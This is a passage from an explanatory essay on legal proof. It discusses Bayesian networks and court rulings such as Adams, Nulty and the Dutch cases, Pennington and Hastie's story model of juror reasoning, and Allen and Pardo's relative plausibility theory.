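The most common objection to whole-case networks is that most of the numbers are guesses. For example, nobody has measured how often cloakroom attendants repeat what barmen tell them. The usual response is a sensitivity analysis, which here varies the entries in the network's probability tables as well as the prior. The table below shows the results for the two witnesses, with ten key-holders and with twenty.

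| Chance that the attendant repeats the barman | Probability of guilt, ten key-holders | Probability of guilt, twenty key-holders |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.53 | 0.34 |

With ten key-holders, the probability stays above one half whatever anyone thinks of the attendant, so it doesn't matter that the 80% is a guess if a civil court reads its standard as a probability above one half. With twenty, the theatre's claim depends on that guess, so the lawyers know to question the attendant about what lies behind it.

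Meester thinks such checks reassure people more than they should, because they make small changes to one network without changing its structure. He expects that two teams working independently on the same case would draw very different networks and get very different results. Errors in guessed numbers also multiply, so an analyst who overestimates each of ten independent likelihood ratios by a factor of two overstates the combined strength of the evidence about a thousandfold.

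Defenders of networks reply, as they do about priors, that a juror who reasons in words makes the same guesses without showing them. A juror who says "they both saw her with the box, so it must be true" has assumed that the attendant was not repeating the barman. An explicit table at least lets the other side challenge that assumption. A network also prevents some contradictions. To adapt an example of Meester's, an analyst might put the probability that Dana is a thief at 0.2 overall, at 0.8 if she was short of money, and at 0.5 if she was not. Those figures can't all be right, because the overall probability must lie between the other two. Network software computes the overall figure from the tables, so this contradiction can't arise. Meester accepts that this is an advantage.

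The reply is right that verbal reasoning contains hidden assumptions, but those assumptions need not all have precise values. A juror can think the barman "probably" influenced the attendant without having a view on whether the chance is 60% or 80%, and in the theatre with twenty key-holders both figures lead to the same civil verdict. A range represents that state of mind more accurately than a single number, but with dozens of ranges the posterior may run from near zero to near one. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) points out that the software shows only how a rational observer who agrees with the model should change her beliefs. Someone who rejects the model learns much less from its output.

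### R v Adams and the English jury

The English courts faced the question in a rape case where the only evidence against the defendant, Denis Adams, was a DNA match. A prosecution expert testified that the probability of a match with an unrelated man was 1 in 200 million. According to the Open University's summary of the evidence in Adams's favour, the victim had described a man of 20 to 25, and Adams was 37. She also did not pick him out at a line-up, and he had an alibi.

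The defence expert, the statistician Peter Donnelly, suggested that the jurors should work through the whole case mathematically. Some invented figures show why this might help a defendant. Suppose 200,000 men could have been the attacker, and the evidence in Adams's favour was twenty times as probable if he was innocent. Before the DNA evidence, the odds of guilt are then about 1 to 4 million. A DNA match with a probability of 1 in 200 million raises them to 50 to 1. But if the true match probability was 1 in 2 million, the odds are only 1 to 2, and Adams is probably innocent. A juror who heard "1 in 200 million", but not how to combine it with the other evidence, might never realise that the verdict could depend on how accurate that figure was.

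The jury convicted Adams in January 1995, and the Court of Appeal overturned the conviction in April 1996 in *Regina v Adams*. The judges strongly criticized the use of Bayes' theorem, although they did not need to do so to decide the case. They thought jurors should evaluate evidence using their common sense and knowledge of the world, not a formula. They added that two jurors who give an item of evidence different numbers can presumably settle the difference only by averaging, which represents neither juror's view, and that the task is even harder for twelve jurors applying the theorem as a single jury.

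The averaging problem is less serious than it looks. Jurors who reason in words also disagree about how strong each piece of evidence is, and a jury can convict without agreeing on a probability, because each juror can reach a separate conclusion and vote on it. The judges' doubt that ordinary jurors could do the calculation at all is a stronger objection.

Adams was retried, and Donnelly (2007) describes trying to explain Bayes' theorem to the judge and jury. The second jury also convicted him (Times Higher Education, *Probable cause?*). The Court of Appeal upheld the verdict in a second appeal, reported in 1998. It held that expert evidence should not encourage juries to attach mathematical values to the non-scientific evidence in such a case, but it left the DNA statistic itself in use.

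### Nulty and the probability of past events

A later English judgment went further, in a civil case with no jury and no expert on probability. In April 2005 a fire broke out at a recycling centre near Milton Keynes. The trial judge was left with two serious possible causes: a cigarette end dropped by Michael Nulty, or sparks from an old electric cable left live. Nulty, an experienced electrician and former part-time fireman, was unlikely to smoke among waste paper, but the cable theory required a remarkable series of coincidences, possibly including a rat that gnawed through hard plastic insulation. The judge found for the council, reasoning that if the other possible causes were very much less likely, the cigarette became "in law" the probable cause.

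On appeal, the council's barrister defended this reasoning by arguing that, if the list of causes is complete, the court can give each a probability and see whether one exceeds 50%. Lord Justice Toulson (2013), in *Nulty & Ors v Milton Keynes Borough Council*, called that approach "intrinsically unsound". In his view, a future event can have a percentage chance, but a past event either happened or did not. He warned of "pseudo-mathematics" and held that no rule of law treats the least unlikely cause as proven. The court must decide whether the case for believing the explanation is stronger than the case for not believing it. He thought it was stronger here, and dismissed the appeal.

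Legal probabilists can answer the remark about past events, because by probability they mean a degree of belief. Toulson himself wrote that a court gives the answer it believes is more likely to be right than wrong, which is a judgement of probability about the past, made without a number. His result also agrees with Bayes' theorem, as a reader commented under Understanding Uncertainty's *Court of Appeal bans Bayesian probability (and Sherlock Holmes)*. Suppose that on any such afternoon there was one chance in 1,000 that Nulty would start a fire with a cigarette and one in 100,000 that the cable would start one. Both are unlikely beforehand, but once there has been a fire that nothing else could have caused, the cigarette is a hundred times as probable as the cable.

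The argument depends on the condition "if nothing else could have caused it", and Toulson's caution makes good sense on this point. He relied on *The Popi M*, a case about a ship that sank in calm seas. The owners blamed an unseen submarine and the insurers blamed wear and tear. The trial judge thought the submarine extremely improbable but accepted it after ruling out the insurers' specific theory. The House of Lords reversed him, partly because the wreck lay too deep for divers to inspect, so nobody could know that the list of causes was complete. It held that the owners had failed to prove their case. A probabilist would assign some probability to unknown causes, as with the burglar in the theatre case, and the probability of the submarine might then fall below one half.

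### Dutch courts and reports on the whole case

The clearest rulings on whole-case Bayesian analysis come from the Netherlands, where both prosecutors and defendants have submitted such reports. According to Meester, by 2019 they had done so at least five times in a few years, and the courts had dismissed every report. *Rechters en Raadsheren over Bayes* (Prakken, 2020) examines four of the rulings. Prakken, who works on law and artificial intelligence, influenced two of them, because the judges had asked him to assess the reports.

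The best-known case is that of the Breda Six, three men and three women who had served prison sentences for a robbery and murder at a restaurant in 1993 and said they were innocent. When the appeal court in The Hague reconsidered the case, prosecutors submitted a Bayesian analysis by Frans Alkemade, a climate physicist. The court upheld the convictions in October 2015 (NL Times, *Breda Six convicted again in 1993 restaurant owner killing*, 2015), but it disregarded Alkemade's conclusions because the judges considered the method too unreliable, in the current state of science, for a complex criminal case. The following year, another appeal court set aside a second report by Alkemade, about a series of arsons.

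The philosopher Ton Derksen wrote reports for defendants, with no more success. In 2016 a trial court held that whether the prosecution has proved a charge "is not a question that can be answered by probability theory", in Meester's translation. It added that Derksen's result depended heavily on which evidence he selected and how he valued it, and that the court valued it differently. In 2018 the appeal court in 's-Hertogenbosch rejected his calculation that another defendant was 98.3% likely to be innocent. It gave four general reasons: the method assumes that all items of evidence are independent, there may be no reliable numbers for its inputs, its priors are subjective and cannot be tested, and degrees of belief may not have to obey the axioms of probability.

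Prakken thinks these reasons vary widely in quality. The first applies to Derksen's simple multiplication but not to Bayesian networks, which exist largely to represent dependence. The complaint about subjectivity is too sweeping, because statistics, expert knowledge and common sense all provide some basis for a probability, though not an equally good one. Philosophers still dispute the last point. Meester has some sympathy with the court on it, and gives the example of a crashed car that had two people in it, with nothing to indicate who was driving. A person might have little belief that either particular one of them drove, and ordinary probabilities cannot express that. But Prakken argues that if a dispute among philosophers were enough to exclude a method, judges could use no theory of proof.

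In his view the strongest reason is that correct mathematics does not make the inputs reliable. Alkemade had to estimate the value of confessions, hair, bloodstains and medical findings about the time of death, but he was not an expert in any of them. Relying on common sense instead raised a legal problem, because Dutch law leaves matters of general experience to the judge. So even a well-built network would be problematic as expert evidence if most of its inputs came from common sense. Prakken points out that the same objection applies equally to an expert who assesses a whole case by comparing scenarios or arguments.

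Judges and lawyers can still use the method themselves. Stevens and Meester agree with the 2016 court that Derksen had taken over the judge's role, and with its suggestion that a Bayesian analysis might help a judge to select and weigh evidence. Lawyers can use one before a case reaches court. In *Using Bayesian networks to guide the assessment of new evidence*, Smit, Lagnado and colleagues (2016) designed a framework for deciding whether new forensic findings justify an appeal. They developed it in response to a real conviction that had rested mainly on an audio recording, in which later analysis revealed sounds that nobody had considered at the trial.

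### Likelihood ratios for a single finding

Courts are much more willing to hear a likelihood ratio for one forensic finding than a Bayesian network of a whole case. Dutch experts regularly report such ratios for DNA, fingerprints and footprints, and sometimes for the possible causes of an injury. The expert gives only the ratio and leaves the prior probability and all the other evidence to the court. This avoids most of the objections to Alkemade and Derksen, provided the expert knows the field and has data.

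In England, a likelihood ratio helped to free Barry George, whom a jury had convicted of murdering the television presenter Jill Dando. The main evidence was a single particle of firearm residue in his coat pocket. The trial jury heard that such a particle was improbable if George had not fired the gun, but not that it was about equally improbable if he had. A forensic expert later put both probabilities at 1 in 100, a likelihood ratio of 1, and George won his appeal in 2007. The Encyclopedia reports that the expert compared different pairs of hypotheses at different points in his evidence, so even this much simpler calculation was open to doubt.

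Three years later, in *R v T* (2010), the Court of Appeal limited the practice. An expert had used likelihood ratios to assess how well a defendant's trainers matched shoe prints at a murder scene. The court quashed the conviction. It considered the figures on how many people owned such shoes too uncertain to support a mathematical formula, unlike the much firmer statistics for DNA. The concern about data was reasonable. But an expert who says that a print gives "moderate support" must still have some idea of how common the shoe is, and leaving out the formula can make that estimate harder to challenge.

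Judges can also misread a sound likelihood ratio. The 's-Hertogenbosch court that rejected Derksen's report accepted DNA evidence in the same case. The laboratory had written that cell material on the victim's neck could have come from the defendant, with a match probability below one in a billion. In its judgment, the court restated this as "the fact" that his DNA was there. Prakken notes that this is strictly the prosecutor's fallacy, though it may have made no practical difference with so small a match probability. In 2024 and 2025, Dutch courts ruled on a case of alleged insurance fraud involving many car collisions. Prakken and Mackor identify three problems that made the Netherlands Forensic Institute's report in that case especially difficult for the judges to deal with, and they urge experts to state probabilities as clearly as they can.

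## The story model of how jurors decide, and the experiments behind it

In the 1980s, the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed the story model to describe how jurors actually reason, whereas the disputes over Bayesian networks are mostly about how fact-finders should reason or what experts may tell them. Pennington and Hastie proposed that jurors build a causal story and match it to a verdict.

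*Explanation-Based Decision Making* (Pennington and Hastie, 1987) gives several reasons why a trial encourages this approach. Witnesses give a great deal of evidence, in an order that often has little to do with the order of events. The evidence also has gaps, because often nobody saw the crucial moment, and the rules of evidence keep out much of what people know about motives. The significance of one statement may also depend on several others. For example, the usher's sighting of Dana added nothing once the jury knew about the paint.

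### From evidence to verdict in three stages

A juror builds a story from the evidence, knowledge of similar events, and expectations about what a complete story contains. Pennington and Hastie took these expectations from research on how people understand stories. An episode normally has an initiating event, a goal, an action, consequences and accompanying states. In the prosecution's story about Dana, her debt falls due, she wants £1,500, she takes the cash box, and she pays her creditor on Monday. The accompanying states are that she has a key and the office is empty. If no witness explains why she wanted money, a juror will notice the gap and probably fill it by inference.

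Jurors with different experiences can therefore construct different stories from the same evidence. In *What's the story*, Hastie (2008) suggests that this is why black and white Americans reacted so differently to the verdict in O.J. Simpson's murder trial. The defence claimed that a racist detective had planted evidence. Black Americans knew of many more cases of police misconduct, which made that story easier for them to construct and more plausible.

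Jurors must also learn what the possible verdicts mean, which the judge usually explains in abstract terms at the end of the trial. Pennington and Hastie propose that a juror remembers each verdict as a list of features: who did it, in what state of mind, in what circumstances, and by what action. These features roughly match the parts of an episode, so a juror can compare them with a story fairly easily.

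Jurors' existing ideas about crime can interfere with their judgment. Hastie and Pennington, in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, point out that "kidnapping" makes many people think of a child and a ransom note, and that conviction rates are lower for kidnappings that don't fit this picture. Jurors also interpreted unfamiliar legal phrases by imagining what the defendant could have done. In one case, the judge's instruction on self-defence required the defendant to "exhaust all means to avoid combat". Jurors often misread this to mean that he should never have been at the scene of the fight, and so had lost the right to claim self-defence.

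Finally, the juror matches the story to a verdict. This can take some thought, since the juror may have to decide whether a man "pinned against a wall" was "unable to escape". If the story does not satisfy every feature of a guilty verdict beyond a reasonable doubt, the juror should acquit. A juror who believed that Dana carried off the box thinking it held stage props would have a good story, but it would not match theft.

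The model's central claim is that the verdict depends directly on the story and only indirectly on the evidence. In Pennington and Hastie's account, a juror uses each new item of evidence to extend or repair the story, rather than to revise a probability as a juror using Finkelstein and Fairley's table would.

### The certainty principles

Jurors use several "certainty principles" to choose a story and decide how confident to be in it. The Jury Expert's *Jury Decision Making in Excuse Defense Cases* (2015) lists them as coverage, coherence, uniqueness and goodness of fit.

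Coverage is how much of the evidence the story accounts for. Dana's story that she went to fetch a ladder covers the paint and the usher's sighting, but not the cash until she adds that she had been saving. Coherence combines completeness (the story has all the parts of an episode), consistency (it does not contradict itself) and plausibility (it resembles events the juror knows of or can imagine). A story is unique if no other coherent story competes with it. If Dana's story and the prosecution's are both coherent, a juror will be less sure of either. Goodness of fit is how closely the accepted story matches the features of the verdict.

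The principles have no fixed weights, so they do not predict what a juror will do when one story is more complete and the other more plausible. *The Convergence of Explanatory Coherence and the Story Model* fills this gap with ECHO, a computer program that calculates how well a set of claims fit together. Given the stories that Pennington and Hastie's mock jurors had told, ECHO produced the same verdicts as the jurors. Adding the trial testimony, which was inconsistent, made two jurors' stories more coherent even though those jurors had chosen very different verdicts. The same evidence can therefore strengthen opposing stories, so a juror who notices only that her own story has become more coherent has learned little about which one is true.

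### The 1986 interviews

Pennington and Hastie (1986), in *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, showed a film of a murder trial to people from jury pools, who each chose a verdict alone. The case, *Commonwealth v. Johnson*, was real. Johnson had killed a man called Caldwell in a fight and claimed self-defence. In long interviews, the mock jurors described the evidence, the possible verdicts and the procedure the law required them to follow.

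The jurors described the evidence as a story rather than, for example, a list of arguments for and against guilt. In this case, those who chose different verdicts told different stories about what had happened, but they did not differ systematically in how they understood the verdicts or applied the standard of proof. This is a little surprising if a standard of proof is a threshold that depends on how bad a wrongful conviction or a wrongful acquittal would be. People disagree about that, so one would expect some jurors to convict simply because they had a lower threshold.

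Pennington and Hastie acknowledge in their chapter of Klein's *Decision Making in Action* (1993) that asking people to explain a verdict practically invites them to tell a story. The interviews could not show that jurors construct stories without prompting, or that the stories influence the verdict.

### The 1988 experiments

Pennington and Hastie addressed these doubts in two experiments, which the website OnFiction summarises. In the first, people read 119 statements from the Johnson case, gave a verdict, and then took an unexpected memory test. Those who voted guilty remembered more statements from the prosecution's story, and also "remembered" statements that followed from that story but had never appeared. Those who acquitted did the same with the defence's story. The readers had apparently constructed a story without being asked to, but they could have decided first and invented it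 afterwards to justify their verdict.

Pennington and Hastie then tested whether stories affect verdicts by varying how easy each side's story was to construct. They played 130 college students a recording of 100 sentences of evidence, 50 from the prosecution and then 50 from the defence. Each side's sentences came either in story order, which followed the original events, or in witness order, which followed the testimony at the real trial. The students then chose between murder and not guilty. The table shows the percentage who chose murder.

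| Order of the prosecution evidence | Defence evidence in story order | Defence evidence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Story order | 59% | 78% |
| Witness order | 31% | 63% |

All four groups heard the same 100 sentences, yet the share of guilty verdicts ranged from 31% to 78%. If the groups were roughly equal in size, each had about 32 students, so each percentage could be off by about 15 points. But chance is very unlikely to explain a 47-point gap. Each side did better when its own evidence came in story order and worse when the other side's did.

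This is strong evidence that stories influence verdicts, but it casts doubt on the quality of those verdicts. Given the evidence, either 69% of one group were wrong not to convict of murder, or 78% of another group were wrong to convict. Under Bayes' theorem, presenting the same evidence in a different order does not change the posterior probability.

Students who heard both sides in story order were more confident than the others, whichever verdict they chose. This does not fit the model well, because by the uniqueness principle two good stories should make a juror less confident. Pennington and Hastie had not predicted the result, though they took it as further evidence that the strength of the rival story matters. Perhaps people feel surer of a choice when they understand both options.

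### The 1992 experiments

Story order probably doesn't change verdicts just by making evidence easier to remember. In the first of three experiments published in 1992, Pennington and Hastie again varied how easily people could construct a story, and the verdicts again changed, although memory for the evidence was equally good in every group. The ease of constructing a story also affected how strongly information about a witness's credibility influenced people's judgments.

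The other two experiments compared people who judged once, at the end of the case, with people who judged after each block of evidence. Those who judged once followed the story model, and neither Bayes' theorem nor a simple updating formula described them well. Those who judged after each block anchored and adjusted, meaning they started from their current opinion and moved it some way towards what the new evidence suggested.

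Anchoring and adjusting can give too much weight to the latest evidence, which psychologists call a recency effect. Suppose a juror starts with a probability of guilt of 0.5 and moves halfway towards the probability each new item suggests. If the first item suggests 0.9 and the second suggests 0.1, she goes up to 0.7 and then down to 0.4. In the opposite order, she goes down to 0.3 and then up to 0.6. With Bayes' theorem, two items with likelihood ratios of 9 and 1/9 would cancel out, and she would finish at 0.5 in either order.

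In Klein's collection, Pennington and Hastie say they would not expect people to construct stories when judging a gamble, weighing a few unconnected items, or making a routine diagnosis that follows a familiar pattern. They expected most jurors, but not all, to use stories. Hastie's later review describes twenty students who thought aloud about whether a company should pay punitive damages. Fifteen relied mainly on a narrative of the events, three organised their thoughts around the legal requirements, and two fitted neither description.

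### Verdicts that change the evidence

In the story model, jurors use the evidence to build a story, and the story leads them to a verdict. Dan Simon, who works on law and psychology, and other researchers have found that leaning towards a verdict also changes how jurors see the evidence, making the evidence for that verdict look stronger and the evidence against it weaker. Researchers call this process coherence-based reasoning and the change in how people rate the evidence a coherence shift.

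Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, used a case developed by Simon and his colleagues, in which a company accuses an employee of stealing from its safe. An eyewitness confidently places him at the scene, but someone else saw him shortly afterwards somewhere hard to reach in that time. Before reading the case, participants rated similar facts in harmless settings. For example, they were told that an eyewitness was 99% confident of having seen a certain person bring flowers for a colleague, and they rated how far this showed that the person had done so. They gave ratings again after reaching a verdict, and comparing the two sets showed that they had re-evaluated the evidence in light of their decision.

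Some of this can be reasonable. If other evidence shows that Dana took the box, a doubtful witness who says he saw her take it is more likely to be right. But a juror who then treats his testimony as fresh evidence against her is counting the other evidence twice, which is the mistake that worried Tribe. Jurors can do this without noticing, because each item seems convincing when they consider it.

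Feelings about a party can have a similar effect. *Jurymen Seldom Rule Against a Person That They Like* reports three studies of civil cases in which some of the evidence had nothing to do with the defendant or his behaviour. Mock jurors who felt more contempt, disgust or outrage towards him interpreted even that evidence less favourably to him. For example, they agreed more strongly that the plaintiff's wife had lost many years with her husband. The less favourably they interpreted the evidence, the more likely they were to find him liable and the more money they awarded. Warnings may not prevent such effects. The research review in *Diverging Decisions* (Burd, Hans and colleagues, 2025) describes mock jurors who distorted new evidence to fit their existing beliefs even though the judge had told them not to.

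Simon (2019), in *Thin empirics*, argues that this process could lead a fact-finder to dismiss evidence that ought to raise a doubt, and could turn hesitation into a firm belief that the defendant is guilty. This is a serious problem for the Ninth Circuit's standard, which depends on whether jurors are "firmly convinced", because their certainty may partly result from having chosen a verdict.

### Who speaks last, and when jurors judge

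Coherence-based reasoning could favour the side that speaks first, because jurors interpret later evidence in light of its version, or the side that speaks last, because its evidence is fresh in their minds. Earlier studies of mock jurors had found both effects. Engel and colleagues ran two experiments, with 221 and 332 participants, and both showed a recency effect, which favours the side that speaks last. Asking participants halfway through which verdict they were leaning towards made no difference. The effect could matter in practice, because German law gives the defendant the last word, while in American federal criminal trials the prosecution has a final rebuttal.

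Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, found that the effect of the order of evidence may depend on how people give their judgements. They wrote a case loosely based on Sally Clark's, with four items of evidence for each side, and recruited 159 people. Some gave a judgement after every item, and on average they put the probability of guilt at 67% if the prosecution's evidence came last and 48% if the defence's did. Others judged after reading each side's evidence as a whole, and for them the order made no significant difference. In a second study, with 93 people in the analysis, participants judged the first side item by item and the second as a whole. The average was 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last, a difference that could be due to chance.

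This supports the 1992 finding that people reason differently when they judge as they go. It fits less well with the results of Engel and colleagues, whose participants showed a recency effect even when they gave only a final judgement. Those participants could not go back to an item after seeing it, which may have given the last items an advantage.

Qiao and Lagnado also asked participants how probable each piece of evidence was if the defendant was guilty and if she was innocent, then used each person's answers to calculate the probability of guilt implied by Bayes' theorem. People who judged item by item mostly came close to this probability. People who judged each side as a whole did too if the prosecution came last, but if the defence came last they put the probability of guilt at 0.50, while their answers implied 0.63. Pennington and Hastie had found larger departures from Bayes' theorem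 in item-by-item judgements. Agreeing with Bayes' theorem at each step still did not prevent the recency effect. This may be because small errors accumulated, or because the value people gave an item depended on what they had already read.

Both teams varied which side came first, while Pennington and Hastie's 1988 experiment varied whether each side's evidence was in the order of events. A finding that the order of the sides makes no difference therefore doesn't contradict the 1988 finding that the order of evidence within each side does.

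The strength of the rival story also affects verdicts. Hastie's review reports experiments by McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) in which a weak defence story produced more guilty verdicts than no defence story. This fits the idea that jurors compare stories, because a mediocre prosecution story looks better beside a worse one. The effect need not be irrational, since a juror may reasonably suspect that a defence offering a weak story has no better one.

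### Groups and verdict forms

Pennington and Hastie mainly studied jurors individually, although real jurors deliberate together. Individual judgements still matter a great deal, since in Kalven and Zeisel's research the verdict that most jurors favoured on the first ballot became the jury's verdict more than 90% of the time.

But jurors sometimes reach a verdict that differs from what they believe happened. In *3D-printed models in the courtroom*, four mock juries considered a case involving human skeletal remains. Two convicted and two acquitted. In one of the juries that acquitted, all three jurors whose beliefs the researchers recorded thought the defendant was guilty but did not think the evidence was sufficient. "We went against our actually natural instincts," one of them said. In the story model, jurors apply the standard of proof when they match an accepted story to a verdict, but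 these jurors seem to have applied it to the story itself.

Burd and colleagues tested whether the form of the verdict affects what jurors decide. Jurors giving an ordinary general verdict decide who wins, while jurors giving a special verdict answer factual questions and the judge works out the result from their answers. In the first experiment, 267 mock jurors read about a defamation claim. In the second, 292 heard a mock trial and deliberated in groups, and those using the special form also had to give reasons. In both experiments, jurors using a general verdict were more likely to find for the plaintiff.

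One possible explanation is that jurors skip legal requirements when nobody takes them through the list. Only one of Hastie's twenty students fully considered every requirement for punitive damages. Skipping requirements helps the plaintiff, who has to prove all of them. A persuasive story about a greedy company may then be enough to win, even if the plaintiff hasn't proved every requirement.

### What the experiments can show about law

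The 1986 and 1988 studies all used the Johnson case, and their participants knew that no real defendant's freedom was at stake. Hastie and Pennington acknowledged that they had not studied extremely violent crimes or cases with racial or political overtones. Feelings about the defendant may well influence jurors most in such cases.

The experiments also can't show whether stories lead jurors to the truth, because the researchers had no independent way to know whether Johnson had acted in self-defence. Burd and colleagues cite research in which mock jurors reached verdicts more in line with the evidence when it was arranged chronologically rather than by legal issue. So stories can help people use evidence well. But a verdict that agrees with the evidence may still be wrong if the evidence is misleading, and a false story can be more coherent than the true one.

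Pennington and Hastie describe how jurors decide, but they do not recommend it. They found that jurors give too little weight to the credibility of witnesses and the strength of the inferences from evidence to conclusions, and they advise judges to emphasise both in their instructions. They also observed four trial judges, who seemed to construct stories too but paid more attention to both. The judges often chose a verdict by comparing the story with an earlier case they remembered. With only four judges, this was no more than a pilot study.

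The findings' implications for law became a pressing question when Pardo and Allen (2007) linked the story model to relative plausibility, their own theory of legal proof. Simon tends to agree that their theory describes legal proof best, but he thinks the story model is too narrow to support a general theory of fact-finding. He criticises Allen and Pardo for calling their claim empirical without offering testable hypotheses or data, and he thinks they overlook the distortions that come with judging evidence as a whole.

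Hastie (2019), in *The case for relative plausibility theory*, makes a similar distinction. He considers relative plausibility the most valid, though sketchy, description of how ordinary fact-finders such as American jurors reason. As an account of how they should reason, he calls it a promising start, but he still considers the Bayesian approach the leading contender, partly because its supporters have applied it to many realistically complex problems. So one of the two psychologists who developed the story model does not think it refutes legal probabilism as a theory of good reasoning.

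Descriptions of how jurors reason can still help people who want to improve how they reason. Kolflaath (2019), in *Relative plausibility and a prescriptive theory of evidence assessment*, treats them as a step towards a theory of how fact-finders should assess evidence. Such a theory could let jurors keep their stories and add checks where the experiments show them going wrong, such as assessing each witness before settling on a story. But Qiao and Lagnado's results suggest that jurors who judge evidence item by item may give too much weight to whatever they hear last.

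## Allen and Pardo's relative plausibility theory

Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, two American scholars of evidence law, agree with Pennington and Hastie that fact-finders consider the evidence as a whole. In their relative plausibility theory, a trial is a comparison between explanations, usually the ones the parties put forward. They claim that this view explains how jurors think and also makes the most sense of the rules of evidence, the standards of proof and judges' control over juries.

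### How the theory developed

Allen started from problems with legal probabilism. In the 1970s the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen had described several paradoxes that arise if a standard of proof is a probability threshold. In *A Reconceptualization of Civil Trials* (1986), Allen proposed that civil courts should instead compare the plaintiff's and the defendant's accounts of what happened.

By 1997 Allen was describing the theory in much the same terms as today. Callen (2018), in *Spotting a Preponderance*, quotes him as writing that "the question is the relative plausibility of the parties' cases" and not the cardinal probability of a state of affairs (its probability on a scale from 0 to 1). Allen described a trial as a series of moves in which evidence favouring the plaintiff is enough until the defence produces contrary evidence, and the plaintiff must then respond.

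In *Juridical Proof and the Best Explanation* (2008), Pardo and Allen connected the theory with inference to the best explanation. They thought scholars had been wrong to neglect explanation-based reasoning, and used it to analyse single items of evidence as well as whole cases. On this view, the paint on Dana's sleeve counts against her because the theft would explain it, and counts for less once her trip to fetch the ladder explains it too.

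Allen and Pardo gave the fullest statement of the theory in *Relative plausibility and its critics* (2019), where they argued that their field was moving from probabilism to "explanationism". They answered twenty published commentaries in *Clarifying relative plausibility* (2019). One commentator, Frederick Schauer, thought it was too early to announce such a shift, and they agreed with him that whether it is happening is an empirical question. Schachtman Law's *The Relative Implausibility of Relative Plausibility* (2025), a critical blog post, accepts that the theory seems to have a fair amount of support among American legal academics. Pardo still defends the theory in *Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof* (2025), with particular attention to how judges decide whether a party has enough evidence.

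### The decision rules

| Standard of proof | What the fact-finder decides |
|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | Whether the best available explanation favours the plaintiff or the defendant |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Whether the explanation for the party with the burden is much better than its rivals, not just slightly better |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Whether there is a plausible explanation of guilt and no plausible explanation of innocence |

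(Clear and convincing evidence is an intermediate standard that American courts use in some civil matters.)

In a civil case, an explanation favours the plaintiff only if it includes every element of the claim. If the best explanation of a road accident is that the defendant was driving carefully and skidded on ice, the defendant wins, even if that explanation agrees with the plaintiff's on every other point.

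In a criminal case, however, the prosecution can have the better explanation and still lose. Pardo writes that a defence explanation may raise a reasonable doubt without being the best one, provided it is plausible. If the jurors think Dana probably took the cash box, but find it plausible that she was fetching a ladder and repaid her debt from savings, they should acquit her of theft. A civil jury with the same evidence should find for the theatre, because its explanation is better.

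Kolflaath doubts that the criminal rule involves a comparison like the one in civil cases, and wants Allen and Pardo to say what the jury is supposed to compare. Pardo answers a similar objection from the philosopher Larry Laudan by arguing that lawyers can adapt inference to the best explanation to their own purposes and need not use it exactly as philosophers of science do.

### Where the explanations come from

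American courts rely on the parties to decide what a case is about, a principle the Supreme Court restated in *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020). The parties therefore supply most of the explanations as well as the evidence. Jurors may come up with their own explanation, but the law does not require them to. In the theatre case, a juror might wonder whether a colleague had borrowed Dana's jacket, even if neither lawyer had suggested it.

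This makes the result depend heavily on the lawyers, as Pardo acknowledges. If Dana's lawyer never mentions the jacket and no juror thinks of it, nobody will compare that explanation with the prosecution's. Pardo also limits his account to the United States, so it may not apply to countries where judges direct the investigation.

Allen and Pardo accept that a party may offer the jury several explanations, which the jury can then consider together. The American federal rules of civil procedure also allow parties to plead alternative claims and defences, even inconsistent ones. Offering several explanations is sometimes necessary, because a plaintiff may have good evidence that the defendant was careless without knowing exactly what he did wrong. But a party who offers too many may seem not to know what happened.

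Allen and Pardo judge explanations by several criteria. A good explanation is consistent with itself and with the evidence, covers as much of the evidence as possible, and fits what people already know about the world. It is also simple, meaning it needs few extra assumptions, and it brings together different kinds of facts, which philosophers call consilience. There is no formula for combining the criteria.

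### A civil case under the theory

Suppose a florist's cold room warmed up over a weekend and £8,000 worth of flowers died. She is suing the engineer who serviced it on Friday afternoon, and must prove that he was careless and that his carelessness caused her loss. Her explanation is that he left a valve nearly closed. He blames a power cut at two o'clock on Sunday morning. The jury hears four pieces of evidence:

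- A battery-powered recorder shows the temperature rising from six o'clock on Friday evening.
- The electricity company confirms the power cut, which lasted ten minutes.
- On Monday, another engineer found the valve three-quarters closed.
- The first engineer's worksheet has a space for a final temperature test, and he left it blank.

The power cut cannot have caused a rise in temperature that began 32 hours earlier, so the engineer's explanation is inconsistent with the recorder's readings. It doesn't cover the valve or the worksheet either. The florist's explanation covers all three, and the power cut can be a coincidence. The engineer could rescue his explanation by adding that somebody left the door open on Friday and that somebody else turned the valve before Monday. The first addition is believable, but he has no evidence for either, and the florist needs no extra assumptions. Her explanation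 is the best available, so she should win.

Now suppose the manufacturer has warned that valves of this type sometimes slip shut by themselves. The engineer can argue that the valve slipped after he left. This explains the recorder and the position of the valve as well as her explanation does, and it gives the same cause for the flowers' death. But it does not involve carelessness, so if the jury considers it the best explanation, he wins. The florist can respond that either he left the valve nearly closed, or he knew about the warning and failed to secure it. He was careless in both versions. If the jury still cannot decide whose explanation is better, she loses, because she has the burden of proof.

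The judge also has to consider the explanations, because a federal judge can end a civil case before trial if no reasonable jury could find for one of the parties. According to Pardo, judges making this decision look at whether the evidence is consistent with each explanation, whether important parts of an explanation lack evidence, what would have happened if an explanation were true, how well it fits with background knowledge, and whether there are plausible alternatives. In the florist's case, if the power cut had caused the damage, the recorder would have shown a steady temperature until Sunday morning. That might be enough for the judge to reject the engineer's original defence without a trial. The warning about slipping valves makes the case much closer, so the judge would leave it to the jury and accept either verdict.

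Some philosophers dislike this result. Martin Smith finds it disturbing that two courts with equivalent evidence could reach opposite verdicts. Pardo replies that if only one verdict were reasonable, the judge would normally have a reason to end the case without asking the jury.

### The case against probabilism

Allen and Pardo argue that fact-finders don't have the numbers that probabilism requires. Nobody will tell the florist's jury how often engineers leave valves closed, and a statistic about some wider group of engineers would leave open which group to use. Allen also thinks jurors can't realistically update their prior probabilities as a trial goes on, because the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

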